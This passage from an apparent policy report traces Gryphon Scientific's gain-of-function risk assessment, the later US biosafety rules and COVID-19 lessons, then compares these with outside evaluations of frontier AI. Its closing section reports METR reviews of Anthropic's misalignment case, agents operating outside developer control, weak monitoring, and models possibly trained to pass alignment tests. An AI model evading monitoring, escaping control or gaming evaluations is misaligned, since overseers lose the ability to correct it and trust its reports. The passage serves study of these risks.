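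In his January slides, Lipsitch had also given the board an absolute estimate of 54 expected deaths per laboratory-year for research on modified bird flu, based on Gryphon's numbers and a calculation by Klotz. The group neither adopted nor rebutted this estimate in its May draft. It wrote only that the probability of an accident was "low but non-zero" and that the consequences were uncertain but potentially significant, a statement both Fouchier and Lipsitch could have accepted.

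### Principles for funding decisions

The board recommended that a study of concern pass an extra review before it receives funding. The researcher and the institution would identify the study, and the funding agency would confirm that it was of concern. A department-level panel, with experts in fields such as public health, security, law and ethics, would then judge it against eight principles. The agency would make the final decision and could attach conditions, such as extra training or site inspections. Oversight would continue throughout the work.

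The table compares the principles in the working paper, in the May draft and in the framework that HHS adopted in December 2017.

| Subject | December 2015 | May 2016 | HHS, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | Likely to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field | High impact on its field | Scientifically sound |
| Link to nature | None | The pathogen could arise naturally | The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic |
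| Risks and benefits | The benefits justify the risks | Same | Same |
| Alternatives | No equally effective, safer way to answer the question | Same | Same |
| Safety | The institution can do the work safely | It can also respond to accidents and is committed to safety | Same as 2016 |
| Results | Shared broadly and legally | Same | Communicated responsibly |
| Funding terms | Allow oversight | Also allow changes during the work | Same as 2016 |
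| Ethics | Justifiable | Same | Same |

A risk estimate would be most useful for applying the principle on risks and benefits, but that principle gives no scale for weighing risks against benefits. The group acknowledged in May that a strict calculation was probably impossible. In December it had pointed reviewers to the assessment for information about the risks of a particular study, but the May principles no longer mention the assessment, so reviewers had no instruction to use Gryphon's results.

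The larger change between the two versions was the extra review itself. In December the group had thought existing policies, with additions for some pathogens, could manage the risks without wholly new policies if institutions followed them properly. By May it wanted a new approval step, though preferably within the existing system. It reasoned that making a virus with pandemic potential might create a risk that did not exist before. Steve Eubank had made much the same argument in January when he objected to Gryphon's ratios.

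### Could the board have done without the model?

NSABB could have reached most of its recommendations without the assessment's fault trees or simulations. The October 2014 pause had already focused on transmissibility and the ability to cause disease, and participants at that December's symposium had asked for a narrower category. NSABB attributed the extensive revisions after January to feedback, and it added its recommendation for an independent advisory body after the second symposium.

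The assessment probably had more influence on what the board left out of the category than on what it included. The announcement of the pause had not mentioned work on fast-growing vaccine strains, but the May draft exempts it. Gryphon had found this work critical to vaccine production, and the working group concluded from the assessment that the work posed little risk. Without that analysis, the board would have had to rely on the researchers' assurances.

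What Gryphon had been unable to calculate also influenced the report. The group found that no organization had the authority to collect all the accident data a risk assessment needs, and recommended that the government consider creating a system to collect it. At the May meeting, Ritterson asked for the system to include near misses, and the board agreed.

The board did not always follow the firm's findings. Casagrande told the board in May that the draft did not fit well with his team's findings about experiments on evading immunity. Gryphon had identified that trait as one of the main sources of added risk for some viruses, but the draft treated it only as one possible reason to expect uncontrollable spread. A virus that evades immunity but causes mild disease therefore falls outside the definition. This was defensible because the board wanted to single out viruses that are both contagious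 and deadly, but it chose that combination as a matter of policy rather than because a calculation required it.

### The policies of 2017

On January 9, 2017, eleven days before the end of the Obama administration, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance for the agencies that fund this research. It replaced the term "GOF research of concern" with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". A potential pandemic pathogen is one with the two attributes in NSABB's definition, and it is enhanced if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. Natural viruses do not count as enhanced, however dangerous, and the guidance also exempts surveillance and vaccine development.

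The word "enhanced" resolved the problem Meyer had raised with the marker gene. It also resembles Gryphon's approach of comparing a modified virus with its original form. But it did not fix the inconsistency Casagrande had complained about, because work on a natural strain is exempt from the extra review even if that strain is more dangerous than an enhanced one.

The guidance allowed each agency to resume funding once it had adopted a suitable review process. HHS did so on December 19, 2017, with a framework under which a group within the department reviews proposals for research likely to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. NIH lifted its pause the same day.

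HHS kept the structure of NSABB's eight principles but changed some of the wording. NSABB had required that a pathogen could arise naturally, and HHS instead required that it be a "credible source" of a future pandemic, which is vaguer and gives reviewers more discretion. HHS also kept the rule that an alternative counts only if it addresses the same question. NSABB had settled on that wording in May after Nicholas Evans asked whether alternatives could address similar questions. That wording made it easier for a study to pass, and Evans criticized the HHS version the following year.

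The government did not adopt all of the board's advice. NSABB had wanted oversight of all such research in the United States and by US companies, whoever paid for it, but the 2017 policies applied only to federally funded research. HHS's framework also did not create the recommended system for collecting accident data, so the next risk assessment would lack the same evidence that Gryphon's had lacked.

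Neither policy sets a maximum probability of an accident or a maximum number of expected deaths. Carrie Wolinetz, who was an NIH official during the pause, later told the Senate that the influences on US oversight of this kind of research included commissioned reports, NSABB's advice, congressional action and public comment (Wolinetz, 2024). The assessment was one of many contributions, and the wording of the 2017 policies follows NSABB's far more closely than Gryphon's.

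### Why a risk figure could not decide

Even a reliable number would not have told the board what to do. Take Klotz's 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which came from a tiny chance of a severe pandemic. The working group considered several rules for making decisions, and they give different answers:

- *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of not doing the research is milder than an extra pandemic, this rule forbids the experiment, however small the probability.
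- *Expected utility* means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability. The 16 expected deaths a year would be acceptable if the research saved more lives than that on average.
- A *permissive* approach allows an activity until there is clear evidence of harm, so the experiment could go ahead.
- A *precautionary* approach, in the group's general description, restricts an activity until there is clear evidence that it is safe, so the experiment would have to wait.

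NIH had separately commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. NIH asked him to review the ethical literature and propose a way of making decisions, but not to recommend whether the government should fund the research. He treated acceptability as a spectrum instead of dividing studies into permissible and impermissible ones. A study is more acceptable the better it satisfies eight principles:

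- *Research imperative*: the study addresses an important public health problem.
- *Proportionality*: the expected benefits outweigh the risks.
- *Minimization of risks*: no safer study would bring the same benefits, and researchers take reasonable precautions.
- *Manageability of risks*: society could cope if something went wrong.
- *Justice*: the risks and benefits fall fairly on different people.
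- *Good governance*: decisions reflect the public's values, including its attitude to risk.
- *Evidence*: decisions rest on good evidence about risks and benefits.
- *International outlook*: other countries have a say, because a pandemic would affect them too.

Gryphon's results are relevant mostly to proportionality, minimization and evidence. A lower accident rate would not make a study fairer to people in countries that would never receive the resulting vaccine, or show how much risk the public is willing to accept.

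NSABB adopted much of this thinking but turned the spectrum into a checklist, in which a proposal must satisfy every principle to be funded. A checklist is easier for an agency to apply, and it prevents a large promised benefit from excusing poor safety. But several of its items are matters of degree. To judge whether benefits justify risks, for example, a panel still has to decide how much risk is too much, and the checklist doesn't require it to state that limit.

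### Putting a price on the risk

Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed a different rule in their 2017 paper on pricing externalities. An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision, such as the victims of a laboratory-made pandemic. They argued that the cost of research should include the price of the risk it creates, through either compulsory liability insurance or a state charge.

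This approach avoids the need to express benefits in the same units as risks. Funding agencies already decide whether a project is worth its cost in salaries and equipment. If that cost also included the expected harm to the public, an agency could compare a risky experiment with a safer one in its usual way. Laboratories would also have a reason to reduce accidents if safer laboratories paid less, and insurers would have a reason to find out how often accidents happen.

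The price would still depend on the disputed estimates. If, for example, a scheme valued each life at $1 million, Klotz's 16 expected deaths would cost a laboratory about $16 million a year, enough to stop many projects. The 0.04 deaths implied by Fouchier's highest probability would cost $40,000, which would barely affect a budget. The 2,000 deaths in Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate would cost $2 billion, which would end the research.

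A private insurer is poorly placed to choose among these figures, even though it would lose money by getting them wrong, because no insurer could pay for a pandemic. At $1 million a life, the 90 million deaths in Klotz's calculation would cost $90 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output in 2017. An insurer with $10 billion can lose only that much. With Klotz's one-in-5.6-million yearly chance of a claim, it would break even by charging about $1,800 a year instead of the $16 million needed to cover the full loss, so the premium would leave out almost all of the harm.

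A state scheme avoids this problem because the government can charge for the full expected harm even if it could never compensate every victim. However, officials would have to set the price themselves, and researchers and critics would argue over it as they had argued over Gryphon's estimates. NIH would also be paying another part of the same government, which would matter only if the charge reduced the money available for other research.

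Liability would also be hard to assign. After a pandemic, investigators might never establish whether a laboratory had caused it, or which one. Assigning liability for published results would be even harder, because someone might misuse a paper decades later in another country. A charge in one country could also push the research into countries without one.

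## Laboratory accidents, COVID-19 and US policy, 2018–2026

Gryphon's assessment depended on accident rates that the team had mostly borrowed or assumed, and on judgments about how people would behave in a pandemic. Over the next decade, researchers compiled longer lists of laboratory infections, and COVID-19 tested those judgments.

### Laboratory infections since 2000

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched the medical literature and three online collections of incident reports. They found 94 usable reports, which described 309 laboratory-acquired infections with 51 pathogens, and eight deaths. They also counted 16 pathogen escapes, defined broadly enough to include the smallpox vials found at NIH in 2014, which infected nobody.

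Most of the 309 infections have little to do with pandemics. Half involved a single type of salmonella, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories. Only 43 infections were viral, including four with SARS, one with the virus that causes COVID-19, and one with influenza.

The influenza case could change Gryphon's absolute estimate, which assumed three unrecorded infections at 100 laboratories over 20 years. If the case occurred at one of those laboratories, they would have one recorded infection in 2,000 laboratory-years instead of none. The 95% upper limit would rise from 3 infections to about 4.7, and the estimated return period for a pandemic would fall from about 1,700 years to about 1,050. If it occurred anywhere else, those laboratories would still have no recorded infections.

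The review could not calculate an accident rate because nobody knows how many laboratories or hours of work the 309 infections came from. The United States accounts for 238 of them and China for 11, a difference that probably reflects reporting more than safety. Blacksell and colleagues warned that their count might be only "the tip of the iceberg." They also pointed out that when a disease is common in the community, it is hard to tell whether a worker caught it in the laboratory. Klotz and Lipsitch had made the same point about seasonal flu, the disease Gryphon used for its estimate.

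Case counts differ even for the SARS escapes, which investigators studied closely. Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases in the 2004 Beijing outbreak, while a World Bank chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, gives nine. Blacksell and colleagues count four infected laboratory workers across Asia, two of them in Beijing. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives six laboratory cases, four of them from the same Beijing laboratory. Using six infections rather than four raises any rate based on them by half.

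Williams and colleagues explain that minor laboratory accidents go unnoticed, while anyone responsible for a major outbreak has a strong reason to hide it. The accidents on record therefore tend to be moderately severe, to occur in open countries, and to involve pathogens that the victim could hardly have caught elsewhere. One of their examples is a Dutch laboratory worker who caught polio in 2022 but had no symptoms. The infection was discovered only because researchers were testing sewage for the virus.

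In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis also found that earlier lists were incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on laboratories to report their own accidents. Old accidents are still being discovered, so a list may be missing some even from years long past.

These problems all suggest that three infections is more likely to be too low than too high. But Blacksell and colleagues thought that infections had probably become less frequent since the surveys of the mid-twentieth century, as equipment and practice improved. For one of those surveys, published in 1951, researchers contacted about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections. Unlike the modern review, that survey had a known number of laboratories to divide by, and repeating it would not require any new science.

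### Human error, still unmeasured

Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of infections to procedural errors, such as poor training or misuse of protective equipment. This appears to confirm Gryphon's emphasis on human error, although the share falls to about 41% without the cases caused by one type of salmonella. The review counts needlesticks and spills separately, but these are often human mistakes too, so the true share is probably higher than 41%.

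Gryphon's fault trees required the chance that a worker makes a mistake each time he or she does a task. Neither percentage provides this, because a collection of accidents has no record of the times when the task went well. A smaller Canadian study, *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), has the same problem. It described nine incidents that led to infections, mostly in highly educated people with years of experience. This does not contradict Fouchier, who had credited experienced staff with part of a tenfold reduction in risk, because if most laboratory workers are experienced, most of the infected will be too, even if experience protects them.

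According to Williams and colleagues, safety guidance still relies on expert opinion and on analogies with fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Gryphon had taken its error rates from much the same industries. The chapter also collects several crude estimates of the frequency of dangerous events, including 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures a year, and cites Gryphon's 2015 draft among the sources. It describes all such estimates as extremely tentative. Later estimates may draw on Gryphon's work, so their agreement with it would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

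In 2019, according to Pandora Report, Casagrande proposed spending $10 million a year on the missing research, twice what he and Ritterson had suggested two years earlier, and wanted the federal institute for occupational safety to run the program.

In August 2026, NIH proposed changes to its biosafety rules that could supply some of the data. The institutions it supports would report every confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection and every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until October 19. The existing rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new ones would also cover wild-type agents that cause human disease, so NIH would collect comparable reports on modified and natural viruses for the first time. Gryphon had assumed that people make the same mistakes with both. Even complete reports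 would count only accidents, so calculating an accident rate would still require records of how much work laboratories do.

### What COVID-19 showed about the model

Gryphon regarded wild-type SARS and MERS as viruses that public health measures could usually contain, and the record for those two viruses still supports this view. It put the chance that an infected person would be contagious before falling ill at no more than 13%. A related coronavirus appeared in late 2019, and containment failed almost everywhere. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. The origin of the virus is disputed. In a 2024 study cited by Williams and colleagues, most experts thought a natural origin likely, while about a fifth put the probability of some other origin above 50%.

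COVID-19 is caused by a different virus from SARS and MERS, so it does not refute Gryphon's figures for those diseases. But Casagrande had wanted to describe viruses by measurable properties so that the results would apply to other viruses. It is therefore fairer to ask whether analysts using Gryphon's method would have identified a virus like SARS-CoV-2 as dangerous.

A simple calculation shows which property mattered most. Suppose that everyone isolates perfectly from the moment they feel ill. The only remaining infections are those that people pass on before they have symptoms, so:

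reproduction number with isolation = R0 × share of transmission before symptoms

If every patient is perfectly isolated once symptoms start, a virus with an R0 of 3 and 10% of transmission before symptoms spreads to an average of 0.3 people per case, and the outbreak dies out. If the share is 40%, roughly what early studies suggested for COVID-19, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Inglesby had argued in 2016 that the R0 of SARS was closer to 3 than to 1.4. He may have been right, but isolation could have stopped SARS at either value because people spread it mainly when they were visibly sick.

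Gryphon's model had an input for people who are contagious before they fall ill, with a range of up to 50% for influenza. It could have represented a virus like SARS-CoV-2 if someone had known what value to enter. An analyst assessing an unfamiliar coronavirus in 2019 might well have copied the SARS range, as the team had done for MERS, and would then have concluded that isolation could control the virus.

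COVID-19 also supports Inglesby's complaint that comparison with the 1918 flu could make a global disaster look tolerable. Its case fatality rate, 1.1% in one US estimate, is well below the draft's 5% threshold, though above the revised threshold of 0.35%. By the draft's standard, a laboratory flu strain as deadly as COVID-19 would have carried less risk than research the government was already funding.

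The evidence on social distancing is more mixed. Casagrande had doubted that people could keep it up for months or years, and Inglesby had seen no evidence that it could change the course of a flu pandemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments kept restrictions of some kind for more than a year, and New Zealand and Taiwan kept infections very low until vaccines were available. In many other countries, people cut their contacts when deaths rose and resumed them when deaths fell, and the virus came back in waves. Gryphon's model left out this feedback because the strength and duration of distancing were set in advance for each run.

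Influenza provided a more direct test, because seasonal flu almost disappeared in the winter of 2020–21 while COVID-19 kept spreading. The arithmetic behind Gryphon's revised ranking predicts this sort of difference, since a virus with a higher R0 takes a larger cut in contacts to stop, about 67% at an R0 of 3. That makes it more plausible that distancing would stop today's version of the 1918 virus, with its R0 of 1.2, more easily than the 1957 virus. However, closed borders and masks probably helped to suppress flu as well. People were also reacting to COVID-19, and it is uncertain whether they would accept the same measures for a flu virus that killed one patient in 300.

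### New rules without a new estimate

NSABB returned to the subject during the pandemic and published new recommendations in March 2023. In 2016 it had recommended extra review only for pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It now proposed that a moderate degree of either could be enough. It also proposed that the government drop its blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development, although Gryphon's analysis had supported exempting some vaccine work. The board had new reasons for caution after COVID-19, but no contractor repeated Gryphon's risk calculation for the board.

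The White House followed much of this advice in May 2024 with a policy that combined the rules for research that could be misused with those for enhanced pandemic pathogens. Reason (2025) described it as an attempt to clarify which experiments needed HHS review. The policy relied on researchers and their institutions to assess each project's risks and benefits, and did not provide for a general assessment like Gryphon's.

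The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order did not require a risk estimate either. NIH's June notice to researchers on carrying out the order, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), defined such research as work on a disease-causing agent or toxin that enhances its pathogenicity or increases its transmissibility. The definition set no minimum increase, whereas NSABB's working group had regarded a twofold increase in risk as within Gryphon's margin of error.

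The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could cause "significant negative societal consequences." Agencies may fund work that might fall into this category only after a new independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation, but the agency makes the final decision. The policy replaced both the 2017 guidance and the 2024 rules. It does not cite Gryphon's assessment or commission another.

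The new definition differs from NSABB's 2016 version on several points that Gryphon had studied:

- Weakening the protection that people get from immunity or vaccines can now bring an experiment under the ban by itself. Casagrande had complained in 2016 that the board gave this trait too little weight.
- The consequences that count include harm to agriculture and the economy, both of which Gryphon had left out.
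- One example of a significant consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A bad flu season can do that, so the bar is far lower than a pandemic on the scale of 1918.

The policy describes itself as a move from lists of pathogens to a "risk-based approach," but sets no numerical threshold. Under its definition, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." One expert might take that to mean a 10% chance and another a 0.1% chance.

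The policy also changes who assesses risks and benefits. A researcher whose project might be dangerous must prepare the assessment with a committee at their institution. The committee's members must have no conflicts of interest, and the independent body then reviews the result. This provides the assessments of specific experiments in existing laboratories that Scientists for Science requested in 2014. It also gives a central role to people with a stake in the answer, which was the critics' main objection to Gryphon's interviews. Each assessment will need accident rates that nobody has measured, and two institutions could choose very different rates for the same experiment. Even a rough shared model would have given the review body a common starting point.

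The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, called the policy a single, clear standard in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion.

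The policy did not immediately end the suspension. In a July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that projects already flagged would stay paused until it had its own rules in place. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to publish guidance.

### The model after the contract

Gryphon became part of Deloitte Consulting after two decades of government and commercial work, which had come to include AI safety. Gryphon's reports moved to Pandora Report, a biodefense site linked to George Mason University. The site posted the files from the assessment in November 2024.

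The archive includes slides, bibliographies and supplements on narrow subjects, such as how much air a duck breathes. But its copy of Gryphon Scientific's main report is the draft, in a file dated December 14, 2015, which still uses the 1918 virus as its main comparator. Subbarao's objection changed the result, but readers have to know that already and look for the correction in the later material.

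The assessment is also easier to read than to rerun. Updating it with what COVID-19 revealed about early transmission, for example, would require the working simulation as well as a description of it. The archived files are mostly documents, so an outsider would probably have to rebuild the fault trees from the footnotes and tables. The model for global deaths belonged to BARDA, so anyone updating that stage would need the agency's help or a substitute model. The archive directs questions to Casagrande at Deloitte, but his help depends on his still working there and remembering the details.

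The archive also contains a method that Gryphon drafted in 2022 for judging the benefits of research on human pathogens, the part of the assessment that had been hardest to compare with the risks. Reviewers without specialist knowledge would answer six yes-or-no questions to estimate a project's maximum public health benefit. The method gives more credit to research on pathogens that already circulate in people or farm animals, or soon will, than to research on viruses that are unlikely to evolve naturally. According to a note in the paper, the project is unfinished and the team needs more funding to circulate the method among experts.

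Charles Haas said in 2016 that a risk assessment should be a living document. Gryphon stopped updating its assessment when the contract ended, although much of the information its model lacked could only become available later. A client that wants to keep such a model in use could require the contractor to hand over the working code and all inputs, then pay someone to rerun the model whenever better data arrive. That would have cost NIH more than the original $1.1 million, but probably much less than commissioning a new assessment.

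## What the case suggests about outside estimates of frontier AI risk

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have a problem like the one NIH faced in 2014. They know their own systems best, but few people will take their word alone that the risks are low. Since 2023 they have increasingly asked outsiders to test their models and review their safety claims, and Gryphon was among the first they asked.

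### Gryphon's tests of AI models

In July 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a project with Gryphon in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of AI models. The models sometimes gave accurate, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas, and larger models did better.

Gryphon then helped OpenAI with a controlled experiment, published in January 2024. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about what creating a biological threat would involve. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant.

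AI researchers call this difference "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what people can already get elsewhere. The comparison resembles the one with the wild-type strain in the GOF assessment, since in both cases the analyst asks how much something new adds to an existing danger. Gryphon had to model that difference in 2015, but here it could help measure it. The measurement was rough. Each half of the biologists' group had only 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI also acknowledged that nobody knew how large an increase in scores would mean a meaningful increase in risk.

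### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of the later outside assessment of frontier AI risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In early 2026 METR studied AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control.

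Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers three threats: misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR gave its opinion of the misalignment threat in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

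The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

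The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could correct the impression left by the public report, but their readers had to accept the correction without seeing the examples.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly, because Anthropic's next model will probably be more capable than its last. Wild-type SARS, by contrast, will be about as dangerous next year as it is now, apart from changes in immunity and treatment.

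METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that automated research could speed up technical progress, including progress in AI itself, beyond people's ability to manage the dangers. In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR based its agreement on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

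In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had far more access this time, including extensive non-public data, but could publish much less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

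*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it made an uncertain figure look clearly below two.

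### Models built from expert judgment

METR's reviews end in words such as "low". Other groups have tried to produce numbers, in ways that closely resemble Gryphon's accident models.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each breaks the risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack causes. The team estimated these quantities first for attackers without AI, then for attackers using AI models that reach given scores on hacking tests. Some estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. The team also used language models to simulate experts, because recruiting people for every estimate would take too long. They combined the answers using a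 Monte Carlo simulation.

As an invented example of such a model, suppose that AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, the attacks each one makes by 50%, and the chance of success by 60%. The number of successful attacks then rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6, or about 2.9, although no single factor rises by more than 60%. Errors multiply too, so if the experts overestimated all three factors by 20%, the result would be 73% too high. Random errors partly cancel out across a panel, but errors from a shared overestimate of AI's usefulness to criminals would not.

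For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked experts how likely an attack using a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability for creating worms would become widely available. GovAI warned that the results were highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. By the standard that NSABB's working group applied to Gryphon's results, a tripling is more than noise but less than a substantial change.

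In a 2025 study of a question much closer to the GOF dispute, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% with restrictions on access to models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but one already had by the time the study appeared.

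Gryphon had been reluctant to give an absolute estimate of this kind, and the institute could give one only because it asked for opinions instead of calculating it from accident data. The estimate shows what informed people believe, which is useful to a policymaker who would otherwise hear from only two or three of them, but it doesn't measure the risk itself. At 0.3% a year such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years, and at 1.5% about once in 67, so several decades without one would not show which figure was right.

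Steve Eubank had warned NSABB about multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend a tool that can help with this, the Bayesian network. It is a diagram of uncertain factors in which the probability of each depends on the factors that feed into it, so it can represent a careless laboratory that has more accidents and is also worse at containing them. But a Bayesian network requires more numbers. A factor with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and where data are scarce, people have to estimate all eight by judgment.

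### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. They may estimate risk in numbers or in words, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

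California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to hire any. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be.

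Companies have also made their own promises. Anthropic noted in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under all three arrangements, the company being assessed normally chooses its assessor.

### Where the two cases are alike

The parallels with Gryphon's study are inferred from the two records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, chose bank supervision rather than biosafety as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

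Both kinds of assessor lack the most important rates. Gryphon could at least argue about four infections in CDC's records and a handful of SARS cases, whereas nobody has yet observed a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. Cotra (2026), of METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Gryphon borrowed error rates from aviation and nuclear power, but it is hard to think of an industry whose rates an AI assessor could use.

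The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gryphon's results changed when it replaced the 1918 virus with the 1957 one, and estimates of AI uplift depend just as much on which existing tools the analyst includes in the baseline. If analysts compare each new model with those already on the market, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows. In a hypothetical case, five releases that each raised the chance of misuse by 20% would together multiply it by about 2.5. Gryphon's test for published research had the same weakness, because it counted no further risk once equivalent methods were in print. The latest released model is the right baseline for a company deciding whether to release another, but a government that wants to know whether the world is getting more dangerous needs a fixed baseline, such as internet access without AI, which OpenAI used in its experiment.

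Insiders hold many of the facts in both fields. Gryphon relied on interviews to learn how many animals a laboratory used and what protective equipment its staff wore. METR relied on Anthropic for its internal report, survey results and research data. In both Gryphon's interviews and the survey that METR criticized in May, people who did the work estimated things they had never measured, and their employers had an interest in the answers.

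Paying for outside assessments is an even harder problem for AI. NIH had funded the ferret experiments, but it did not run the laboratories that did them, and NSABB discussed Gryphon's design and results in public meetings. An AI company can be the subject of an assessment while also paying for it and owning the evidence. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. By comparison, Gryphon's contract was worth $1.1 million. Anthropic admitted that there was no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also thought pooled or government funding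 would be better.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are expertise and independence. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can also have a stake in the wider industry. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so part of its income depends on customers trusting models like the ones it will evaluate.

Assessors in both fields also report results without an agreed level of acceptable risk. Anthropic's misalignment argument is a chain of claims much like a fault tree, but it uses words instead of probabilities. Anthropic calls hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and an 80% chance of stopping the harm gets a remaining risk of 0.2%. Another who takes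 them to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, more than 20 times as much. Both could agree that the risk is "low" and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Where they differ

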